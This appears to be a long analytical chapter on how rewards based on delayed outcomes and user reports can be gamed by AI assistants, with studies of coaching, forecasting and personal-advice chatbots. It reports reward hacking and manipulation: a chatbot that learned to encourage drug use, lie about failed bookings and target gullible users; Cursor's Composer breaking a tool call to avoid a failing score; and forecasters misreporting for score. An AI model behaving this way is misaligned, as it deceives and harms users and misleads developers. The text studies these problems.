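In the example, risk adjustment works well if the formula accounts for which patients are sicker. The hospital that operates on everyone has 12 deaths and 12 expected. The one that turns away 50 people has 7 deaths and 7 expected, so it gains nothing by being selective. Without adjustment, surgeons who take the hardest cases look incompetent, so there is a strong case for using it.

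However, the formula can include only what someone has recorded, and a surgeon usually knows more. Suppose the data show only that a patient has diabetes, and the formula gives all such patients a 4% chance of dying. Half of them have mild disease and a true risk of 2%, while the rest have severe disease and a risk of 6%. A surgeon who accepts only the mild cases will have half as many deaths as the formula predicts, without operating any better.

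Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons why adjustment may not be enough. A weak surgeon may do worse than a strong one mainly on very sick patients, so she can hide her weakness by avoiding them. Luck also matters when a record covers few operations. A surgeon of average skill who does 100 operations a year with a 3% risk of death will have five or more deaths in about 18% of years. If results for severely ill patients are harder to predict, a surgeon who fears a bad year has reason to turn those patients away even when the adjustment is right on average.

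The choice of formula also leaves room for manipulation. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review, found that calculated death rates vary with the level of detail in the risk adjustment. It cites one writer's remark that a hospital could try several methods and publish the most flattering result. A developer should therefore fix the formula in advance, as with the baseline for a household's savings.

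A health assistant rewarded for lowering users' blood pressure might send every difficult case to a doctor. This would look responsible, and many of those people should see a doctor, but each referral also removes a likely failure from the assistant's record. As with the savings assistant, the developer should count everyone who asked for help, including those the assistant referred elsewhere. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant would also remove the need for a risk formula.

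### An exercise coach and the watch on the user's wrist

Researchers have begun to collect both kinds of evidence on AI health coaches. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) note in *Bloom* that most earlier studies of coaches built on language models used fixed tests or a single session. They ran a four-week randomized trial with 54 people who wanted to be more active and already wore an Apple Watch. In the trial, 26 people used an app with a chatbot coach. The other 28 used a version that had no language model but still let them plan workouts, sent reminders and showed a garden that grew as they completed their plans.

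| Change over the study | With the AI coach | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity benefits one's health (1–5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity (1–5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Satisfaction with one's physical health | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Activity in the past week, as reported (minutes weighted by intensity) | +334 | +345 |
| Share getting 150 minutes of activity a week, from wearable data | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

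Participants with the coach also rated the advice and the overall experience more highly, and spent 5.6 times as long in the app. A developer who trained on satisfaction or time spent would favor the coach.

The watch data showed no clear benefit from the coach. Both groups took more steps than in the three months before the study, by about 1,680 a day on average, but the increase was an estimated 692 steps a day smaller with the coach (standard error 432; rough 95% interval, 1,539 fewer steps to 155 more). Exercise time, distance and energy burned also favored the group without the coach, but these measures overlap and none of the differences was statistically significant. The share of people reaching 150 minutes a week rose more with the coach, but the extra gain amounts to about three people.

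Jörke and colleagues designed the study mainly to learn how people used the app, and say that detecting a small difference in activity would have taken hundreds of participants. Based on the trial's standard error, a true difference of 400 steps a day would equal two standard errors with about 250 participants. The researchers did not test the survey results for significance either, so the coach's higher satisfaction ratings could also be partly due to chance.

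The coach's advantage appeared in questions about how participants felt about their activity. But when the survey asked how active they had been in the past seven days, the two groups reported almost the same increase, which is consistent with the watch data. If larger trials find the same pattern, a developer without watch data would do better to ask users what they did last week than how satisfied they are.

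The app also measured the share of planned exercise that people completed, which was 87% with the coach and 83% without. This figure looks objective but isn't independent of the coach, which helps write and revise the plans. Someone who plans 150 minutes and does 120 completes 80%, but if the coach persuades her to plan only 120, she completes 100% with the same amount of exercise. One participant said the coach was "talking me out of doing the work", and another complained that it accepted any proposal. Others said that being able to shorten or move a session kept them from skipping it, so an easier plan can also be good coaching. The watch can help show whether easier plans lead people to exercise more, because it counts the minutes regardless of the plan.

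Four weeks may have been too short for the coach's benefits to show. Activity held up better from week to week with the coach, by an estimated 229 steps a day, though this too could be chance. Jörke and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy exercise and forgive themselves for missed sessions may keep going longer. But the belief that rose most with the coach was that participants' current activity was already good for their health. One participant came to see digging in the garden as exercise and reported feeling a little more confident each day. This belief could encourage people to do more, or persuade them that they already do enough. Data from participants' watches six months later would help show which happened.

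## Forecasts scored after the event

A forecaster usually can't influence the event it predicts, whereas the exercise coach could influence both how active people were and how they felt about it. If an AI system puts the chance of rain in Chicago on Saturday at 70%, anyone can look up on Sunday whether it rained, and the score doesn't depend on any user's opinion. The developer doesn't need a comparison case either, because the score measures how accurate the forecast was, not whether it improved anything. In the earlier model of gaming, v is 1 for forecasts, so the only gain left is g, the gap between the record and the real benefit. Waiting therefore works better for forecasts than for any of the help discussed so far, but g can still be large.

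### Why exaggeration costs reward

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of p earns ln(p) if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. If the true chance is 0.7, the average score for a forecast of p is

0.7 × ln(p) + 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
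|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

A user rating these forecasts on the day they are made might prefer 0.9 to 0.7 because it sounds more expert. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 instead lowers the log score by 0.154 points on average, and even 0.5 would have scored better. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting what it believes (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). The log score is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), with lower scores being better. Counting correct calls is not strictly proper, because 0.7 and 0.9 both count as "yes".

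A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The exaggerated forecast in the table gets the better score seven times out of ten, and does worse overall only because it scores so badly the other three times. If the true chance is always 0.7, it takes about 350 independent questions for the advantage of forecasting 0.7 over 0.6 to equal two standard errors.

### Training on events that had already happened

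*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score as the reward for training a language model. The predictor, Qwen3-32B, received news articles published up to a cutoff date and gave the probability of a later event. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the resolver and searched later news to decide whether the event had happened. The resolver stayed fixed during training and didn't receive the predictor's forecasts, so the predictor couldn't influence its decisions.

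The predictor trained on 5,120 questions, making four forecasts for each. Training reinforced the forecasts that scored above the average of the four. Turtel and colleagues then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and on 500 questions generated the same way as the training questions.

| Model, on the Metaculus questions | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
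|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Calibration error measures the gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. A model whose 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time is off by 20 percentage points on those questions. On the 500 generated questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060.

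The starting point was weak, since a forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in yes. If the same was true of these 293 questions, a forecaster who always said 30% would have scored 0.21. Roughly half of the improvement could therefore have come from learning that most proposed events don't happen. The rest would require some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

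All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company in this field whose platform generated the data, though they have released the model and the data for others to check. They used events that had already happened, rather than waiting for outcomes, and hid the later news from the predictor. These outcomes were real, unlike the simulated ones that Liang and colleagues used for shopping, but hiding them from a predictor is difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that publishers update web pages without changing the date, and that models sometimes know about events after their stated training cutoff. Either problem can give a predictor a hint of the answer, which lets it score well without forecasting.

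### Waiting a day for the result

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions about events that hadn't happened yet. The system gathers about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. At 20:00 an AI agent searches the web at least once and gives a probability, which the system stores with a record of the agent's searches. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, calculates a reward from the Brier score and updates the model.

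Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. The trained models also improved on a separate daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

Some of this improvement may have come from the agents learning which sources to search. These included prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these odds can give an agent a substantial advantage. An agent that copies the odds will be accurate but adds nothing for a user who could have looked them up herself. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

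FutureWorld discarded an average of 35.65% of questions over five days because no result was available at the scheduled time. A forecaster can't get a question discarded by stopping a website from publishing the result, whereas Cursor's Composer could avoid a failing score by breaking a tool call. FutureWorld also gives an invalid forecast the lowest possible reward, so refusing to answer doesn't help.

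Discarded questions can still distort what the model learns. Han and colleagues say that some results are missing because events are postponed or canceled, and those are often events that didn't happen on time. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and the system finds results for all 40 but for only 30 of the 60 that didn't happen. Then 57% of the events in the remaining data happened, and a model trained on that data would learn to forecast 57% when the right answer is 40%. Checking again a few days later would recover some of the missing results, and Han and colleagues leave this to future work.

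### When the recorded answer is wrong

A question can also be too vague for the event to settle. Suppose a system forecasts whether a company will "launch" a phone by June, and the company announces it in May but starts selling it in July. Two careful people could disagree about whether the phone launched by June.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such questions by having AI agents check each question's clarity and quality, and whether another agent could find the answer. After filtering and removing duplicates, they kept 1,499 of 14,073 questions. They estimate that about 4% of these still had to be thrown out, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

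Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro then decided the outcomes, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four mistakes: two wrong answers and two answers to questions that the system should have thrown out. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Manual checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking a training set the size of Turtel and colleagues' would take about 1,100 hours.

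Even random errors change which forecasts score best. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true chances, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a share η of the recorded answers are reversed. Under the log score, the forecaster does better by never going below t or above 1 − t, where the best value is

t = 2η ÷ (1 + 2η)

If 5% of answers are wrong, the limits t and 1 − t are about 9% and 91%, so the forecaster earns more reward by forecasting 91% even when it is certain. If 2% are wrong, the limits are about 4% and 96%. This is mild gaming, because the reward rises as the forecasts become less accurate.

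Resolver errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Bosse and colleagues describe a question about whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by a certain date. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. If such additions happen 60% of the time but a resolver finds only half of them, the recorded rate is 30%, and a forecast of 30% earns the most. Turtel and colleagues argue that resolver errors add only noise because the resolver never sees the forecasts. This prevents a predictor from persuading the resolver, but the predictor can still learn the pattern in the resolver's errors from the rewards.

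### Easy questions and lucky bets

A forecaster that chooses its own questions can raise its average score by choosing easy ones, without becoming more skillful. Honest forecasts earn an average log score of −0.056 on events with a 99% chance and −0.693 on coin tosses. In both training systems, the developers chose the questions, and training compared several forecasts of the same event, so an easy question gave no forecast an advantage over the others. An assistant that decides when to offer a forecast could more easily raise its average this way.

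Questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. The model received no news, yet it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. One of the questions asked whether a recall of apple juice would expand to 133,500 cases, a number hardly anyone would ask about unless it had already appeared in the news.

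The Brier score also gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10. A developer choosing by this average would pick the second forecaster, even if the rare events mattered more, as floods might.

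Choosing the top scorer can also favor overconfident forecasters. Suppose the answers to a set of questions all depend on one close election. A forecaster that treats the result as certain will do worse on average than one that allows for both results, but it will score higher about half the time. A developer who tests many versions over a single period may therefore keep the one with the luckiest guess. Testing over several periods, each with different major events, makes this less likely.

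### Forecasts that change the event

The usual theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). Researchers call a forecast performative when it can influence the event. For example, people who hear a forecast of high inflation may rush to buy goods, which pushes prices up.

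Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this as a pull toward the forecast:

new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

Suppose the original chance is 0.7 and α is 0.5. Forecasting 0.7 leaves the chance unchanged and earns −0.611. Forecasting 0.9 raises the chance to 0.8, so the average score is

0.8 × ln(0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.1) = −0.545

The exaggeration that lost 0.154 points when the forecaster had no influence now gains 0.066, because the event has become more predictable. The forecast is still wrong by ten percentage points. Chan proves that with any influence of this kind, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards some misreporting unless the original probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

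The score does not penalize a forecaster for making a harmful event more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. Under the log score and their formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, the highest-scoring forecast is about 97%, which makes the chance of a run about 94%. The best forecast that leaves the bank probably safe is between 5% and 6%, and it scores lower.

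Oesterheld and colleagues show that a developer can remove this incentive by holding the event's chances fixed while adjusting the forecast, then measuring the chances again. In the earlier example, a forecast of 0.9 produces a chance of 0.8, so the next forecast is 0.8. That forecast produces a chance of 0.75, and after more rounds the forecasts settle at 0.7. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, is even safer because a new forecast can't change them.

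Forecasters can also tamper with the record. In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, which the betting site Polymarket used to settle bets, recorded two sudden spikes. On April 15 the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C. France's weather service filed a police complaint for tampering, but investigators had not confirmed the cause when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported on the case in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. If someone did heat the sensor, the bets were settled on a false reading. An agent that can only search the web couldn't heat a sensor, but FutureWorld's question about Dallas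 depends on the same kind of reading.

### Why advice can't be scored in the same way

Advice is meant to influence events, but that influence distorts a forecast's score. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise, which leads a government to introduce social distancing and prevents the rise. A 90% forecast would then score −2.303, the penalty for a bad miss, even though the warning had the effect a good adviser would want. A forecast can also be accurate and do harm, as with the bank run.

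Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome of each option separately, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. The government's decision then no longer makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts are also closer to advice, because they let people compare their options. But people can take only one option, so the outcome tests only the forecast for that option.

An assistant could exploit this. Suppose the student asks how likely each of two laptops is to last through a day of lectures. The true chances are 70% for laptop A and 2% for laptop B. If the assistant tells her so, she buys A, and the forecast for A scores −0.611 on average. If it says 1% for A and 2% for B, she buys B. The forecast for B is accurate and scores −0.098 on average, and nobody checks the false forecast for A because she never buys it. The assistant gets a higher score by steering her toward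 a laptop that will almost certainly fail, because its failure is easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier research. The person making the decision can sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but then some students would get laptop B by chance. Or the developer can tie the reward to how well the decision turns out, which for the student means relying on the battery log again, despite everything it leaves out.

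## Personal advice and companionship, where no outside record settles the matter

A battery log shows whether the student's laptop died, regardless of what the assistant told her. No such record exists for a man who asks an assistant whether to give up a weekly dinner with old friends because it has begun to tire him. In January, the assistant tells him that he is someone who needs solitude, and it repeats this whenever the subject comes up. He stops going to the dinners. In July, he rates the advice five out of five and says he is happier.

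### What a good report could mean

He may be right that the dinners wore him out and he is better off without them. He may also remember the dinners as duller than they were because his memory has shifted, perhaps with the assistant's help, as it did for people who watched the robbery video. Or he may remember them accurately but now want something different, partly because the assistant kept describing him as a man who likes to be alone. His calendar shows the same 25 missed dinners in each case.

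A rating from January would help detect a change in the user's memory. If he gave the dinners seven out of ten then and now believes he gave them four, his memory is wrong. But if he correctly remembers the seven and says he didn't know himself well at the time, no record can show whether he has learned something about himself or adopted the assistant's description of him.

The developer then has to choose which of the user's preferences to score by. Suppose that in January a dinner was worth 3 points to the user and an evening at home was worth 2. By that standard, he lost 25 points by missing 25 dinners. If a dinner is worth only 1 point to him by July, the same 25 evenings at home gained him 25 points. Scoring by July's preferences would reward an assistant for making people easier to please, but scoring by January's would give no credit to an assistant that got him to try running, which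 he expected to hate and now loves.

Comfort is easier to rate than a life decision, because it happens during the conversation. If a lonely woman feels better after talking to a chatbot at midnight, her rating at the end of the chat is the best available measure of that, even if she is a little polite. A month later, she would have to remember how she felt. A delayed question is more useful for finding out whether the chats have reduced her sleep or her time with friends.

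### Training on simulated approval

Training can push an assistant toward changing people even if the assistant has no plan to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot toward the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated version.

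| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs again | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket or a table, but can't see that the booking system has failed | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Play down the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
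| Political questions | Has a strong political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

At the start, the chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was nervous about a critic's visit. The trained chatbot told him that a small dose of heroin was a great idea.

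The researchers set up the simulated users in that setting to approve of such replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It shows what training does if some would, and Williams and colleagues found that very few are enough for a chatbot to learn harmful replies. In a further test, where only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such replies, the chatbot learned to tailor its answers to notes it could see on each user's history and character. When the notes described a man called Mateo as independent, it praised him for admitting that his temper was hurting his family and offered to help. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

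Some invented ratings show why training favors giving harmful replies only to gullible users. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gullible user's rating from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers anyone else's from 0.8 to 0.2. Giving it to everyone would reduce the average rating by about 0.58, while giving it only to the gullible 2% would raise the average by 0.01. A developer watching the average would hardly notice that increase, though the chatbot would be harming 20,000 of every million users. A chatbot actually trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests didn't detect the problem either.

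Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking. When a movie lover asked whether reading subtitles throughout a film festival would be tiring, the chatbot agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass.

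All of this feedback came during the conversation, so the study demonstrates the incentive to manipulate but doesn't test the effect of waiting. Even when the simulated user acted on the advice before rating it, the result came in the next message. For example, a simulated transplant patient who skipped a dose of medication reported feeling wonderful, long before any damage to the new organ was likely to show.

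Delaying the rating would probably affect these settings differently. A couple with no table will find out when they arrive at the restaurant, and their later rating will reflect that. Someone the chatbot talked out of going to the film festival will never find out whether she would have enjoyed it. Mateo might give the chatbot full marks six months later if he has come to believe what it told him about his wife. No one would ask his wife, whose opinion of the advice would be very different.

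Other researchers have argued that manipulation would be worst in systems trained on long-term results, because those systems have more time to change the person. Williams and colleagues trained systems over up to ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two. But the longer training was unstable, and they think their method was too weak to test the idea. They did not train on real users' feedback, which would have been costly and hard to justify ethically.

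### Advice that people followed without lasting benefit

Two large studies followed real people who took personal advice from chatbots, though neither trained a chatbot on their reactions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Eight groups each used the chatbot with a different set of instructions, and a ninth talked to it about their hobbies instead. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

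By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People reported following advice on serious matters almost as readily as on small ones, including 62% of those with the most severe problems.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, covering mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting levels. By the follow-up, both groups were roughly back where they had started. The problem group scored only 0.02 lower (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so talking about a problem did no more for people's well-being than talking about a hobby.

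The best evidence on whether satisfaction and well-being diverged comes from the follow-up, when participants were asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being had also improved more. The two measures agreed, unlike in the shopping experiment, where customers gave high ratings to a chatbot that left them worse off. But the same people answered both sets of questions on the same day in the follow-up, and a good mood would have raised both scores.

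In the hobby group too, members who had followed the chatbot's suggestions gave answers about a point higher than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Without a hobby group, a developer would have seen that three-quarters of users followed the advice and that those who did were happier, and would probably have credited the chatbot.

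The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. One short conversation is also very different from months of daily contact.

The trial also could not have ruled out harm of the kind that Williams and colleagues produced. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the groups did not clearly differ. But only about 240 people in the hobby group returned, so the standard error of the difference was about 1.7 percentage points, and the trial would probably not have detected harm to an extra 2% of people.

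In an exploratory analysis by Luettgau and colleagues, people were more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it had flattered them or sought their approval. The researchers did not vary the flattery, so it may not have been the cause, and their overall measure of sycophancy showed no clear link to whether people followed the advice. If flattery does increase compliance, training a chatbot on how often people follow its advice would encourage flattery, even though that reward might seem more objective than asking people whether they liked the advice.

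### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of repeated contact with a chatbot. Its 992 participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

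The personal information made less difference than repetition did. In all three groups, participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by an average of 0.15 points a day, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points a day. At that rate, a developer who asked about usefulness on day five would get a score 0.56 points higher than on day one. Participants did not find the chatbot's replies any more appropriate over the same period.

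The scores could have risen because people learned how to use the chatbot and had better conversations, or because they preferred the later topics, since the topic changed daily. People who disliked the experience may also have dropped out. About 10% of those who completed the first day did not complete the fifth, and the analysis excludes them.

Participants' views of what chatbots are for also changed. By the end of the week, they found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot (up 0.47 points), seek care from one (up 0.45) and share intimate information with one (up 0.74). They were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people fell in two of the groups, but comfort with asking friends and experts held steady in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a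 chatbot working from a profile may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

The study measured these changes in what people want and accept against a recorded starting point, which developers usually don't have. The record still can't show whether the changes were good for them. A shy man who becomes comfortable talking about his marriage may have gained something, even if he does it with a chatbot. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the change might also have come from answering the same questions twice.

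Akbulut and colleagues' study can't show whether satisfaction and later well-being diverged, because they didn't measure well-being and asked their last questions on the fifth day. But it gives a reason to be careful with self-reports. In the chat logs, personal disclosures increased faster among participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, yet these participants didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did, or report more regret about what they had shared.

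### Rewarding regret, progress and well-being

Anderson and colleagues would like developers to use regret, among other measures. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply would penalize that delay.

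Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to build a longer-term reward. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. A company could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive method is to collect outcomes over time and favor whole conversations that led to less regret or more clarity. For evaluation, they suggest established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with measures specific to the user's decision.

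Most of these measures are self-reports, which the assistant may influence by talking to the user every day until she answers. Regret is especially exposed, because it depends on something that never happened:

regret = imagined value of the option not taken − value of the option taken

Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad on the assistant's advice. She values her present life at 5 and imagines that life abroad would have been a 7, so her regret is 2. Over the next few months, the assistant mentions whenever it can that the company abroad has a poor reputation. She comes to imagine the other life as a 4, and her regret becomes relief, although nothing in her own life has improved. The remarks might be true, in which case she is better informed, but she will never find out what the other life would have been like.

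Progress toward goals is a weak measure because, as with the exercise coach, an assistant can raise it by helping a user set easier goals. Life satisfaction has a similar problem, since people judge it by comparing their lives with what they want. An assistant can close that gap by helping someone improve her life or by persuading her to want less. Persuading her to want less is sometimes wise, for instance if she is miserable because she isn't famous, but a questionnaire gives both the same score.

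Anderson and colleagues would train only on validated follow-up questionnaires, but psychologists validate a questionnaire on people whose scores nobody is trying to raise. Once training rewards higher scores, the questionnaire may stop tracking well-being, and the developer would have to validate it again with users of the trained system.

Anderson and colleagues answer critics who call long-term measurement too noisy and intrusive by pointing out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention. Optimizing for them can also change people's lives, and nobody audits the effects. This is a strong argument for measuring well-being, but a weaker one for training on it. Anderson and colleagues also cite the trial by Luettgau and colleagues as evidence that today's assistants serve people poorly. But the trial compared topics of conversation, not methods of training, so it can't show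 that an assistant trained for well-being would do better.

### Partial records and what they cost

Some records show when a person's life is going badly, though none can confirm that it is going well. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people whose conversations with chatbots ended in delusions. Their families described weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal from other people and lost sleep before an emergency. A watch can record sleep, a phone can record how often its owner calls friends, and an employer's payroll shows whether someone still has a job. The assistant can't improve these records just by persuading the user that things are going well, though it can influence the behavior they measure.

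Sleep, employment and social contact would work badly as rewards. A woman who leaves a violent partner may sleep poorly, miss work and lose half her friends, so a developer who rewarded these outcomes would be training the assistant to advise her to stay. A new parent would score badly on sleep too. Such rewards also impose the developer's idea of a good life on users who may prefer a quieter or less conventional one.

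The records are more useful as a warning. If users of a new version start sleeping an hour less on average, the developer should find out why before releasing it more widely. This use requires much less data about each person. A phone could calculate the change in its owner's sleep and send only that number, without revealing whom she called. Even so, people who most want privacy would probably refuse to share even that, and they may include those in the most trouble.

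Anderson and colleagues also suggest that the assistant itself watch for distress, disrupted sleep or growing dependence, and slow the conversation down in response. That could help a user at the time. But it would be a weak measure of the assistant's performance, because the assistant would be keeping the record and could keep lost sleep out of it by changing the subject.

### Asking other people

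A friend or relative can notice things that a user doesn't. The man who gave up his dinners might say he is content, while his sister sees that he has become withdrawn and irritable. She hasn't spent six months hearing the assistant's view of him, so the assistant has less influence on her report, though it can still affect it through what he tells her.

Asking her seriously intrudes on Mateo's privacy, because the question alone reveals that he takes personal problems to an assistant. He would have to agree to it and choose whom to ask, and he might choose someone who agrees with him. Relatives also have their own interests. Mateo's wife would be an excellent judge of the advice he received, but a controlling husband would give a very low score to an assistant that helped his wife leave him. A developer could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by asking about things the other person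 has seen, such as whether Mateo still comes to family meals, instead of whether the advice was good.

A developer can remove names from a conversation and show it to paid raters who have never used the assistant and have no stake in the user's decision. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person's weaknesses as it did with gullible users. However, the model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

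Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, used raters of this kind. They took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit and paired each with two popular human replies and two AI replies. People experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, counselors and fitness coaches, ranked the replies without being told who wrote them. These raters preferred the AI replies to the most popular human ones, and by a wider margin when judging likely long-term benefit. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

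The assistant couldn't influence these raters, but nobody in the study followed the advice, so the raters could only predict its long-term benefit. They also knew only what each person had written in one post. A stranger who reads that a man wants to skip a dinner with friends can't tell whether those friends are good for him. Outside raters are therefore better at spotting flattery, bad reasoning or pressure in a conversation than at deciding what the person should have done.

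A user's own earlier judgment can partly make up for the lack of an outside record. Before the advice begins, the developer could ask the user which changes in himself he would welcome. If he writes that he wants to worry less about what his mother thinks, and six months later he does, the assistant has helped him change in a way he wanted. If he has also stopped caring about his friends, which he didn't ask for, an outside rater could read the conversations to see how that happened. This method respects his wishes more than a developer's list of good outcomes would, but he can't list changes he has never imagined, and the rater has to read very private conversations.

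### What a randomized group adds

A developer could randomly assign users to either a version trained for well-being or the ordinary version, and later ask both groups how they are currently doing. The group using the ordinary version would provide the comparison that a personal report lacks, as the hobby group did in the study by Luettgau and colleagues.

Randomization does not remove a distortion that only one version causes, however:

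difference in reports = difference in well-being + difference in how people report it

If one version leads users to describe their lives more cheerfully, that will look like a benefit even in a perfectly run trial. Asking users again after a month without either version could show whether the difference lasts, but it might last because the assistant helped them or because it changed their standards. Some users would also lose support they rely on during that month, so a developer would need to offer them other help and let them leave the trial at any time.

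A developer can learn more by comparing several kinds of evidence within the same trial. Suppose users of the new version report better lives, but they sleep no better, see their friends no more often, and seem no better to their relatives. They may still be happier, since people can become happier without any of those things changing. But the developer would have good reason to delay training on the reports until outside raters had read a sample of the conversations, starting with those of the users whose answers had changed most.
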